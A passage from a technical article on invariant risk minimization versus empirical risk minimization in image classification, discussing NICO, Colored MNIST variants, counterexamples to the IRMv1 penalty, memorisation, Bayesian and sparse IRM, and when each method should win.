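The remedy in CaaM is to learn the splits. Its attention module gives each feature a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, passes a share $a$ to the object features and passes the remaining $1-a$ to the context features. Training then alternates between two steps:

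1. With the splits fixed, train the object features to predict the label equally well in every split. Train a separate classifier on the context features, and require the two sets of features together to predict the label as well.
2. With the network fixed, move pictures between splits so that the context classifier violates invariance as much as possible.

Each round produces a new division of the data, so the model faces many divisions instead of one. The table gives test accuracy on NICO in per cent:

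| Version of CaaM | ResNet-18 | T2T-ViT7 |
|---|---|---|
| Splits from context labels | 45.77 | 37.54 |
| Learned splits | 46.62 | 37.61 |
| Random splits in each round | 43.38 | 36.15 |
| Network restarted in each round | 44.46 | 35.46 |

Random splits lowered the score by 3.2 points on ResNet-18, so the choice of splits matters. Learned splits have a much smaller advantage over labelled ones, equal to 11 pictures on ResNet-18 and one on the transformer if the test set has 1,300 pictures. CaaM already scored 4.3 points above IRM with the labelled splits, so most of its lead must come from other parts of the method, such as the attention module.

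### Sheep, bears and separate backgrounds

The other explanation is derived from IRM's definition and is not a published finding about NICO. Suppose there are two environments of equal size. One contains only pictures of animals on grass, 90% sheep and 10% bears. The other contains only pictures of animals on snow, 10% sheep and 90% bears. A shape detector identifies either animal correctly 80% of the time on both backgrounds.

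When the detector reports a sheep on grass, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.973$$

On snow, the same report is right with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.308$$

The shape-based detector works equally well in both environments, but an animal that looks like a sheep is more likely to be a sheep in one than in the other. No single classifier based on shape is therefore optimal in both, so shape fails IRM's test even though it is a good feature.

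The background satisfies IRM's invariance constraint because its supports do not overlap across environments, as in the earlier example of an all-grass and an all-sand country. Shape and background together satisfy it for the same reason. They also have the lowest risk, with a cross-entropy of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the background alone and 0.50 for shape alone. The exact IRM solution is therefore the same as the ERM solution.

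That solution is as bad as a model that looks only at the background. An animal that looks like a bear but stands on grass has a 0.69 probability of being a sheep, so the solution labels every animal on grass a sheep and every animal on snow a bear. It is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% if the proportions reverse, whereas a model that used only shape would be right 80% of the time in both cases.

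IRMv1 penalises shape less because it checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the risk. If the shape detector is equally good at both species, its overconfidence about one cancels its underconfidence about the other, and the penalty is zero. If it recognised 90% of sheep and 70% of bears, the derivatives of the risk with respect to this scaling would be about −0.06 and +0.06. But using shape and background together also gives zero penalty, and at lower risk, so IRMv1 selects that combination too.

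Environments that mix the backgrounds behave differently. Suppose that sheep and bears are equally common in both environments, and that the background matches the animal (grass for sheep, snow for bears) in 90% of pictures in one and 80% in the other. This is the design of Colored MNIST. The table compares the probability that the animal is a sheep under the two designs:

| What the model sees | Grass only | Snow only | Mixed, 90% match | Mixed, 80% match |
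|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a sheep | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| On grass | 0.900 | never occurs | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Looks like a sheep, on grass | 0.973 | never occurs | 0.973 | 0.941 |

With mixed environments, shape is the only stable cue, and IRM can reject the background.

Merging NICO's contexts does not produce such mixtures, because nearly every context still appears in only one environment. The derivation then predicts that IRM will behave much like ERM, which is close to the measured results. It does not predict the sharp drop with one environment per context, which probably has a more practical cause, such as the tiny environments or contexts that the network cannot recognise reliably.

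The derivation also suggests that learned splits could improve on context labels even if over-adjustment never occurred. In the sheep and bear example, a split like EIIL's on Colored MNIST would put sheep on grass and bears on snow in one environment, and sheep on snow and bears on grass in the other. Both environments would then contain both backgrounds, so IRM could reject the background.

### An experiment with non-overlapping features

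Experiments on coloured digits support part of this derivation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that a deep network can get around IRM by learning features that reveal which environment a picture comes from. They built a version of Colored MNIST with three colours, in which the environments also differ in their mix of classes:

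| Environment | Share of class 1 | Usual colour of class 1 | Usual colour of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 90% | Green | Red |
| Second training environment | 10% | Blue | Red |
| Test | 50% | Red | Green or blue |

In training, a digit has its usual colour with probability $\rho$. As in the original dataset, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The environment alone would predict the label with 90% accuracy in training, and colour predicts the environment well.

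Guo and colleagues found that IRM's accuracy fell steeply once $\rho$ exceeded 0.75. Their fix adds a second penalty that makes the distribution of features, given the class, similar across environments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the stronger of their two versions, which trains a second network to guess the environment from the features:

| Method | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.90 |
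|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

In principle, the fix works for the sheep and bear example. The detector recognises a sheep 80% of the time in either environment, so shape passes the matching test. The background fails because every sheep stands on grass in one environment and on snow in the other. But matching can also discard a cause, as in the earlier example with one cause and one effect, and here it stopped helping at $\rho = 0.90$.

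IRM still beat ERM by more than 20 points throughout, so the network escaped the penalty only partly. The drop may also have a second cause. Guo and colleagues assigned digits to environments according to the label, so shape does not satisfy the invariance condition in their data, although they state that it does. A digit whose shape indicates class 1 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.96 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The exact form of IRM would therefore reject shape here, as it does with the sheep and bears.

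### Balancing the classes within each context

If sheep and bears were equally common on both backgrounds, the difficulty would disappear without any penalty. Let $y$ be the class, $s$ the shape and $c$ the context, and suppose that for a given class the context does not affect the shape. Then

$$P(y \mid s, c) = \frac{P(y \mid c)\,P(s \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid c)\,P(s \mid y')}$$

The context affects the best prediction only through $P(y \mid c)$, the mix of classes in that context. If this mix is the same in every context, the context cancels out and the best prediction uses shape alone. ERM then learns to ignore the background, and an animal that looks like a sheep is a sheep with probability 0.8 on both grass and snow.

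Giving each picture the weight $P(y)/P(y \mid c)$ can balance existing data. On grass, each sheep gets a weight of 0.56 and each bear a weight of 5. This adds noise, since an average over the weighted pictures is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 36% as many pictures. Weighting also cannot supply a missing combination, so the gaps in NICO matter here too.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove a general version of the sheep and bear result. They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the class, and that the environments depend only on the spurious features and the label. Under these assumptions, if the mix of classes differs between environments, every predictor that meets the invariance condition depends on the spurious features.

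They tested the effect on digits with two spurious features, a colour and a small patch. Their method groups the images so that the spurious features say little about the label within a group, then weights them so that every group has the same mix of classes. All the grouped versions below use the IRMv1 penalty, and the figures are test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Tuned on test data | Tuned on familiar data |
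|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Groups from a reference model, unweighted | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Groups from a reference model, balanced | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Groups from the true spurious features, balanced | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Groups from the true spurious features, wrong weights | 59.4 | 58.8 |

Without the weights, IRM did no better than ERM. Ideally, the weights remove any link between the spurious features and the label, so ERM on the weighted images might do as well as IRM.

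Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) compared ERM and IRM on balanced data in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*. They used a generative model to infer the hidden context of each image, then filled each mini-batch with images of different classes that shared nearly the same context. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, this raised ERM's accuracy from 14.3% to 69.8% and IRM's from 13.1% to 63.8%. A model that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. With balanced batches, adding the IRM penalty therefore lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

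Balancing helped much less on other data. Across the seven DomainBed datasets, it raised ERM's average from 66.6% to 68.2%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from Colored MNIST. Wang, Saxon and colleagues point out that one of the seven, a set of rotated digits, is already balanced. Each environment has its own rotation as a "context", but every class is equally common. Even with these different contexts, ERM scores 98.0%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

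Qi and colleagues call generalisation to new contexts "trivial" when every class has the same mix of contexts. They trained ERM on Colored MNIST with evenly spread colours, and its accuracy stayed stable on test sets with different colour biases. They also warn that context labels are usually incomplete. Annotators can easily label a scene as "grass" but not the finer differences between stretches of grass, so balancing by label may leave some of the bias in place.

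The classes have to be balanced within each context, and balancing them within each environment does not always achieve this. Guo and colleagues balanced the two classes within each training environment, and IRM did not improve. In their data, colour still predicts the class within an environment. At $\rho = 0.80$, a red digit in the balanced data belongs to class 0 with probability 0.89 in both environments, so IRM does not rule out red as a cue. Balancing the classes within NICO's merged context groups could fail in the same way, because each group still contains several contexts with different mixes of animals.

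### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment on NICO could separate the two explanations by using only complete combinations. Sheep, rats, horses, elephants, cows and monkeys all appear on grass, on snow and in forest, so these 18 pairs leave no gaps and need no merging. The researchers would train ERM and IRM on three arrangements of the same size, then test both on new pictures with every pair equally common. The explanations make these predictions:

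| Environments | Mix of animals in each context | If missing pairs and merging are to blame | If separate backgrounds are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context each | Very uneven | IRM beats ERM | IRM is level with ERM |
| One context each | Even | Both do well | Both do well |
| All contexts, in different proportions | Very uneven | IRM beats ERM | IRM beats ERM |

The first arrangement distinguishes between the two explanations. The third is a control that tests whether IRM can work on these photographs at all. IRM had no clear advantage in a similar test in OoD-Bench, which used animals and vehicles, and neither explanation accounts for that result. A more likely reason is that the test's two training environments were too alike, so the control's environments would need to differ more.

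NICO is probably too small to compare ERM and IRM precisely. The 18 pairs contain about 2,000 pictures in total. If exactly one of the two methods were right on 30% of the test pictures, it would take about 3,000 test pictures for a two-point gap in accuracy to be twice its standard error.

NICO++ would suit the experiment better because all 80 of its classes share the same ten common contexts, most with at least 200 pictures per class. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *NICO++* that the contexts of the original dataset "are not aligned across categories".

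IRM and ERM have also performed about equally on NICO++. In *Change is Hard* (2023), IRM reached an average accuracy of 84.4% and ERM 84.5%. On the worst group, IRM scored 40.0% and ERM 37.6%. However, another method also scored exactly 40.0% with no variation between runs, which suggests that the group contains very few pictures. A shared set of contexts has therefore not been enough to give IRM a clear lead. To find out why, researchers would have to vary the mix of classes and the make-up of the environments separately.

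## How a model can satisfy the penalty without being invariant

Even with well-chosen environments, IRMv1 can produce a model that is not invariant. Its penalty only measures whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in some environment. A model can satisfy it while relying on a spurious feature, or by memorising its training images. In other cases, the penalty is too weak to change the model or so strong that the model learns nothing.

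### The two-bit problem

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues give a small counterexample in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. They reduce Colored MNIST to a label $Y$ and two inputs, shape $X_1$ and colour $X_2$, each either +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. Colour differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which changes between environments. The loss is half the squared error.

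Because of the symmetry of the problem, it is enough to look at predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. With $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$, the penalty is zero in environment $e$ when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from another's leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives either the constant zero or the correct rule, $w_1 = a$. The other is

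$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These two extra solutions use colour and still have no penalty. (Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically.)

In their main example, shape is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The extra solution with the plus sign is then $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, whereas ERM learns $0.692X_1 + 0.246X_2$. The supposedly invariant predictor gives colour more weight than ERM does. The table compares the losses, with "scalar IRM" for the version that tests only rescaling:

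| Colour wrong | ERM | Exact IRM | Scalar IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% (test) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The paper reports 0.28 for ERM at test, but the predictor it lists gives 0.30. Scalar IRM selects the extra solution because that solution has a lower training loss than the correct rule. IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM to the extra solution as $\lambda$ grows, so in this example a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on colour.

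Comparing its predictions with the true averages shows how the solution passes the test. The figures are for inputs whose shape is +1:

| Colour | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with shape | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| Disagrees with shape | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

The predictor is a little too confident when colour agrees with shape and not confident enough when it disagrees. In both environments, these two errors cancel in the derivative, so multiplying every prediction by the same number cannot reduce the loss. A classifier that could adjust the two cases separately would need different adjustments in each environment to minimise the loss, so this predictor does not satisfy exact IRM.

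Adding environments of the same kind does not remove the problem. The derivative in the penalty is linear in $\beta_e$, so if it is zero for two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero for all of them. Scalar IRM returns to the correct rule only if colour is wrong in roughly 29% to 71% of training examples on average, because the correct rule then has the lower training loss.

The extra solutions exist only when $a^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, which means that shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time or more than 85.4%. For logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. IRMv1 avoids this failure on the original Colored MNIST because the label noise, which also leads ERM to prefer colour, is 25%.

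They then trained neural networks on Colored MNIST, 100 times per method, with random settings. (Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to help choose IRMv1's settings and had chosen ERM's arbitrarily.) With squared loss, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original version. On the version with 10% label noise, the two had about the same test loss, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM if optimised perfectly. IRMv1's failure was clearest when the network processed shape and colour in separate branches and colour was the stable feature. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

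Kamath and colleagues did not test NICO. Its labels are nearly free of noise, so a perfect shape detector would fall in the dangerous range. But a ResNet trained from scratch on a few thousand pictures does not have one, and in OoD-Bench the best methods still misclassified about a quarter of the test pictures. The example also concerns confidence more than accuracy. In it, ERM, exact IRM and scalar IRM all give shape the larger weight, so they make the same decisions and are right 90% of the time in every environment. This failure could therefore leave NICO accuracy unchanged. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that gains in accuracy do not show how invariant a model's features are, and compares IRM variants by how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

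### Invariant predictors that fail at test

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to −1, 0 or +1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Using both features together is not invariant, because their combined relation to the label changes across environments.

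The environments differ in how often the second feature is zero and therefore uninformative. This happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}+2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ lies between $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The losses are

$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$$

If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second feature. In the worst test environment, that feature is almost always zero, and the loss approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. The first feature would have kept the loss at 0.47.

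Something similar could happen with photographs if a reliable cue, such as an animal's legs, is visible in most training pictures but hidden by snow in the test pictures. But a network would normally use other parts of the animal too. The example depends on an unusual setup where using both cues breaks invariance, so it is better evidence against a general guarantee than an explanation of the weak results on NICO.

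Limited data also cause a problem, because two samples from the same distribution differ slightly. A relation that is exactly invariant in the population is therefore almost never exactly invariant in the data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which scalar IRM finds the correct rule and shifted the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. Scalar IRM then returned the constant zero. IRMv1 tolerated the shifts when $\lambda$ was small, but above a certain value of $\lambda$ it also returned zero.

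Sampling errors in NICO are larger than that. Each training environment in OoD-Bench contains 1,640 pictures. If a stable cue is right 75% of the time, its measured reliability in two such samples will typically differ by about 1.5 points by chance, while the reliability of the background differs by only 2.4 points. Strongly enforcing equality could therefore penalise a good cue almost as much as the background. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing the shared classifier to be slightly worse than the best one in each environment, but they leave open how to do this in practice.

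One encouraging result applies to exact IRM when the inputs and labels have finitely many values and the environments form a smooth family (technically, their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters). Almost any two environments are then enough to identify every invariance that holds throughout the family. The proof for the scalar version requires a continuum of training environments.

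### Memorised training pictures

Memorisation is a danger throughout training, not only in a long warm-up, because the penalty vanishes as the loss approaches zero. With labels coded as −1 and +1, the margin $m$ is the label times the logit, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its derivative with respect to IRMv1's dummy classifier is

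$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

If every example in an environment has the same margin, the penalty there is:

| Margin | Loss | Derivative | Squared derivative × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.269 | 723 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.033 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.00045 | 0.002 |

At a margin of 10, the penalty adds almost nothing to the loss, even with $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The penalty is the same whether the margin comes from the animal's shape, the background or some accidental detail of each picture.

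Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that this affects the exact form of IRM too. The loss cannot be negative, so if a model has zero loss on the training examples of every environment, no other classifier can improve on it in any of them. The model therefore meets the invariance constraint and has the lowest possible training risk, which makes it a solution of IRM on the training sample, whatever features it uses. Logistic loss only approaches zero, but the same reasoning applies in the limit.

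*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* extends the argument to models that fit the data well but imperfectly. If the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, then

$$\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

in every environment, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change as $w$ changes. The reason is that a smooth loss close to zero cannot have a steep slope, since a small step downhill would then make it negative. The bound matters most when a spurious feature alone gives a low loss in all training environments. On the OoD-Bench version of NICO, a model that uses only the background can reach a cross-entropy of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for colour on Colored MNIST.

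In the closing dialogue of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a student remarks that when the input fully determines the label, the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment. Clear photographs nearly meet this condition. But zero error on a training sample does not imply zero error in the environments that supplied it. On NICO, the ideal model and one that has memorised the pictures would both have almost no training penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with their predictor, which behaves like ERM only on data far from the training data.

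Lin and colleagues found, as had the paper that introduced V-REx, that ERM on Colored MNIST eventually removes the penalty by memorising the training data. By then, 60% to 70% of test predictions were still sensitive to colour. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images. Networks trained with IRM penalties also ended with almost no penalty, but 20% to 40% of their predictions remained sensitive to colour. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) makes the more general claim that fitting every training example can provably rule out invariance.

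Reducing the training set shows how much damage this can do. The figures are test accuracies on Colored MNIST in per cent. BIRM is the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, and the last column is for ERM trained without the spurious colour:

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | BIRM | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 69.12 | 69.97 | 72.45 |
| 20,000 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 63.35 | 67.02 | 69.45 |
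| 10,000 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 43.17 | 66.40 | 66.99 |
| 5,000 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 32.55 | 60.01 | 64.15 |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 is only 5 points ahead of ERM. The NICO task in OoD-Bench has only 3,280 training images, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, compared with roughly 300,000 in the network used here. Memorisation is therefore a plausible reason why IRM does not beat ERM on NICO.

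A large network alone does not make IRM fail, however. Lin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ColoredObject, a dataset of photographed objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds, where IRMv1 reached 71.4% and ERM 49.8%. The background matched the object in 99.9% of pictures in one training environment and 70% in the other, a far larger difference than in OoD-Bench's version of NICO. Researchers could test whether memorisation hides a difference on NICO by computing the penalty on held-out pictures from the training environments. If it were much larger there than on the training pictures, memorisation would explain the low training penalty.

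### Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM

BIRM, short for Bayesian IRM, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. For given features, it estimates one distribution $q$ from all the training data and a separate distribution $q^e$ from each environment. It then trains the features to maximise

$$\sum_e \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w)\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

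where $D^e$ is the data from environment $e$. The bracket multiplied by $\lambda$ is negative when classifiers fitted to one environment explain its data better than the shared ones do. Averaging over many classifiers makes the comparison less dependent on one that happens to fit the sample.

Estimating all these distributions exactly would be slow, so Lin and colleagues approximate them with Gaussians and obtain each environment's distribution by taking one gradient step from the shared one. They also use the same random draws for both distributions, so much of the sampling noise cancels. BIRM took 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 with the small network and 1.1 times as long with ResNet-18.

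Ordinary remedies for overfitting helped much less than BIRM. With 10,000 images, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 35.6% to 49.8%, and adding early stopping raised it to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. BIRM reached 66.4%. With ResNet-18, BIRM scored 78.1% on ColoredObject, almost 7 points more than IRMv1. On CifarMnist, which joins a photograph to a misleading digit, it scored 59.3%, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for ERM without the digit. BIRM reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since it averages only over the final classifier and the rest of the network can still memorise pictures.

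Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, limit the size of the network instead. They first analyse a linear model with invariant, spurious and random features. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them can reach zero loss and zero penalty. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can do so without using any invariant features. Neither result depends on how the environments differ, so better environments do not prevent this.

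Their experiments on Colored MNIST are consistent with this. With all 50,000 images, IRMv1's test accuracy fell once the hidden layers had more than 160 units, although its training accuracy kept rising. ERM, with or without colour in the images, improved steadily as the network grew.

Sparse IRM gives each part of the network a switch and allows at most $K$ of them to be on:

$$\min_{v,\Phi,m}\; L(v,\ m\odot\Phi) \qquad \text{with } m_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } \sum_i m_i \le K$$

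Here $L$ is the usual IRM objective, $v$ the classifier and $m$ the list of switches. During training, each switch is on with an adjustable probability, which makes gradient descent possible. The limit on the network's size is meant to leave no room for the many spurious and random features, so that the network must use the few invariant ones. It applies from the start because a network trained at full size may already have ignored the invariant features, and pruning it afterwards would remove them for good. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods.

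The argument is less convincing for datasets like NICO, where a single spurious feature such as grass may be easier to represent than the shape of a sheep. Their theorem supporting sparsity also covers only the linear model. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, calls its own result the "first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of the original formulation, which implies that the 2022 proof for finite samples was flawed.

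### Penalty weight, batch size and warm-up

The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to change the model but small enough to let it learn. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why a spurious feature keeps some influence at any finite $\lambda$, as in the earlier example with one cause and one effect. They analyse a model in which a feature's influence is the product of two trained weights, as in a simple two-layer network. When these weights are small, the IRMv1 penalty grows with their fourth power, while the benefit of using a predictive feature grows with their square, so the benefit outweighs the penalty near zero.

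For a penalty with only this fourth-order term, the remaining influence $\beta$ of a feature that the model uses is

$$|\beta| = \frac{|a| - \mu}{m + \lambda\gamma}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $\mu$ the weight decay, $m$ the curvature of the loss and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. With $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a penalty weight of 100 halves the influence and one of 10,000 leaves about 1% of it. IRMv1 also has higher-order terms, one of them negative, so the influence need not fall steadily as $\lambda$ increases and may drop suddenly at large values.

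Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in small networks trained on artificial data, and extended the tests to MNIST images. Raising the penalty also damaged the stable features, and the damage began at a lower penalty with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The range of useful penalty weights is therefore probably narrower on small datasets. IRM scored 41% on the ten-animal version of NICO, where a complete collapse would have given about 10%, so it did not collapse completely, but it may have suffered milder damage of this kind.

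Batch size has a smaller effect. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed that nearly all earlier work on Colored MNIST computed each update from all 50,000 images. They argue that training this way lacks the randomness that helps a network escape poor local minima. Batches of 1,000 raised IRMv1's average accuracy across several test environments from 67.13% to 68.33%. The average over seven IRM methods rose from 67.02% to 68.44%, and the gap between best and worst shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. Some published rankings of IRM methods may therefore reflect batch size. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less, with averages between 67.25% and 67.63%.

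This is unlikely to explain the results on NICO, since researchers normally train ResNets with small batches, where noise is the greater danger. For a model that uses only the background in OoD-Bench, the true squared derivative is about 0.0016 in each environment. With 32 pictures per environment in a batch, sampling error adds 0.008 to 0.016 on average, five to ten times the true value. IRMv1's two-batch estimate avoids this bias but is still noisy.

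Zhang and colleagues also warn that accuracy in a single test environment can make a model seem invariant when it is not. They recommend testing a model across many environments and measuring how much its accuracy varies. They compared the IRM methods, including BIRM and Sparse IRM, on seven datasets but did not use NICO. The two main NICO comparisons each used one fixed test set, so even a high score for IRM would not have shown that its model was invariant.

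*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proposes to change the penalty itself. It squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so errors on different examples can no longer cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla_w \ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),y)|^2\,\big] \ \ge\ \big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2$$

This form can also imitate more varied environments by giving some of the existing ones negative weights. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier IRM variants on artificial data and four image datasets. However, noisy labels keep the new penalty above zero even for an ideal model, at about 0.23 in each environment for the ideal shape-only model on Colored MNIST. The penalty also vanishes when every example has a large margin, so it does not prevent memorisation.

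The most direct evidence about optimisation on NICO comes from OoD-Bench, where Ye and colleagues varied the penalty weight and the warm-up. With 32 pictures per environment at each step, their longest warm-up of 10,000 steps is almost 200 passes through the training data, probably enough for a ResNet to memorise them. A good warm-up length may be hard to find when a large network memorises a small dataset quickly. Qi and colleagues' IRM run on the photographs in PACS, also trained from scratch, failed to converge. But Ye and colleagues published only the accuracy of the selected models, so their results do not show whether the problem for IRM on NICO was memorisation, a poorly timed penalty or environments that were too similar.

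## When the data favour IRM and when they favour ERM

With unlimited data, IRM can beat ERM only if ERM learns the wrong predictor. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* shows that whether ERM does so depends on how the spurious feature became related to the label.

### Three ways for a background to predict a label

Suppose that an animal's shape determines its label, apart from some random noise. The background can then behave in three ways:

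- It gives no further information about the label once the shape is known. Only the mix of pictures changes between environments, which statisticians call covariate shift.
- It is an effect of the label, like the colour in Colored MNIST.
- It shares a hidden cause, or confounder, with the noise in the label.

Under covariate shift, the best prediction from the whole picture is the same in every environment, and both methods converge on it. In the other two cases, this prediction uses the background and changes between environments, so ERM keeps using the background however many examples it gets.

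*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* also calculates how many training examples are enough for each method. The formulas assume a choice among $M$ candidate models and allow a probability $\delta$ of failure:

| Kind of shift | Method | Sufficient number of examples | Finds the right predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$ | Yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | $\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4M}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$ | Yes |
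| Effect or hidden cause | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$ | No |
| Effect or hidden cause | IRM | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$ | Yes |

Here $\nu$ is the acceptable excess risk and $\epsilon$ is the size of the IRMv1 penalty. $L$ and $L'$ are upper bounds on the loss and on its derivative with respect to the dummy classifier.

Under covariate shift, the upper bounds on how much data the two methods need are almost equal. With a million candidate models and $\delta = 5\%$, the logarithm in the first term is 17.5 for ERM and 18.2 for IRM, a difference of 4%. IRM's second term does not grow with the number of candidate models, so it matters less as that number increases. Because these are only upper bounds, the amounts of data the two methods actually need may still differ.

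The guarantee in the last row bounds the squared distance between IRM's weights and the correct ones by $\epsilon$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The proof covers linear and polynomial models, and the number of environments must grow as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$. With 100 inputs and degree 2, this means on the order of 10,000 environments.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

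The same paper tests these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. Each has two training environments and a test environment in which the misleading pattern reverses:

- **Effect:** This is the original dataset, with 25% label noise and colour error rates of 10% and 20% in training and 90% at test.
- **Hidden cause:** The colour depends on whether the label flipped, not on the label itself, with the same three error rates.
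- **Mixed:** The first rule colours 80% of the images and the second rule colours the rest.
- **Selection:** No labels flip and the colours start out random. The experimenters then keep mostly images whose colour matches the label in training, and mostly mismatches at test. This is the covariate shift.

The table converts the published test errors into accuracies, in per cent, for different numbers of training images:

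| Version | Method | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | ERM | 22.0 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| | IRM | 22.9 | 25.1 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 67.2 |
| Hidden cause | ERM | 34.8 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| | IRM | 34.4 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 53.0 | 55.1 |
| Mixed | ERM | 34.6 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 40.3 |
| | IRM | 33.0 | 38.9 | 48.5 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Selection | ERM | 52.7 | 76.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 91.9 |
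| | IRM | 57.2 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

The results match the theory. In the first three versions, IRM improves steadily with more data, while ERM barely improves. In the selection version, both methods improve with more data, and which one performs better changes several times.

The hidden-cause version is the hardest for IRM, which does only slightly better than guessing. In this version, colour alone does not predict the label, but it helps when combined with shape, because a green digit in training has probably had its label flipped. A network that uses this rule is right on 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, but on only 10% of the test images.

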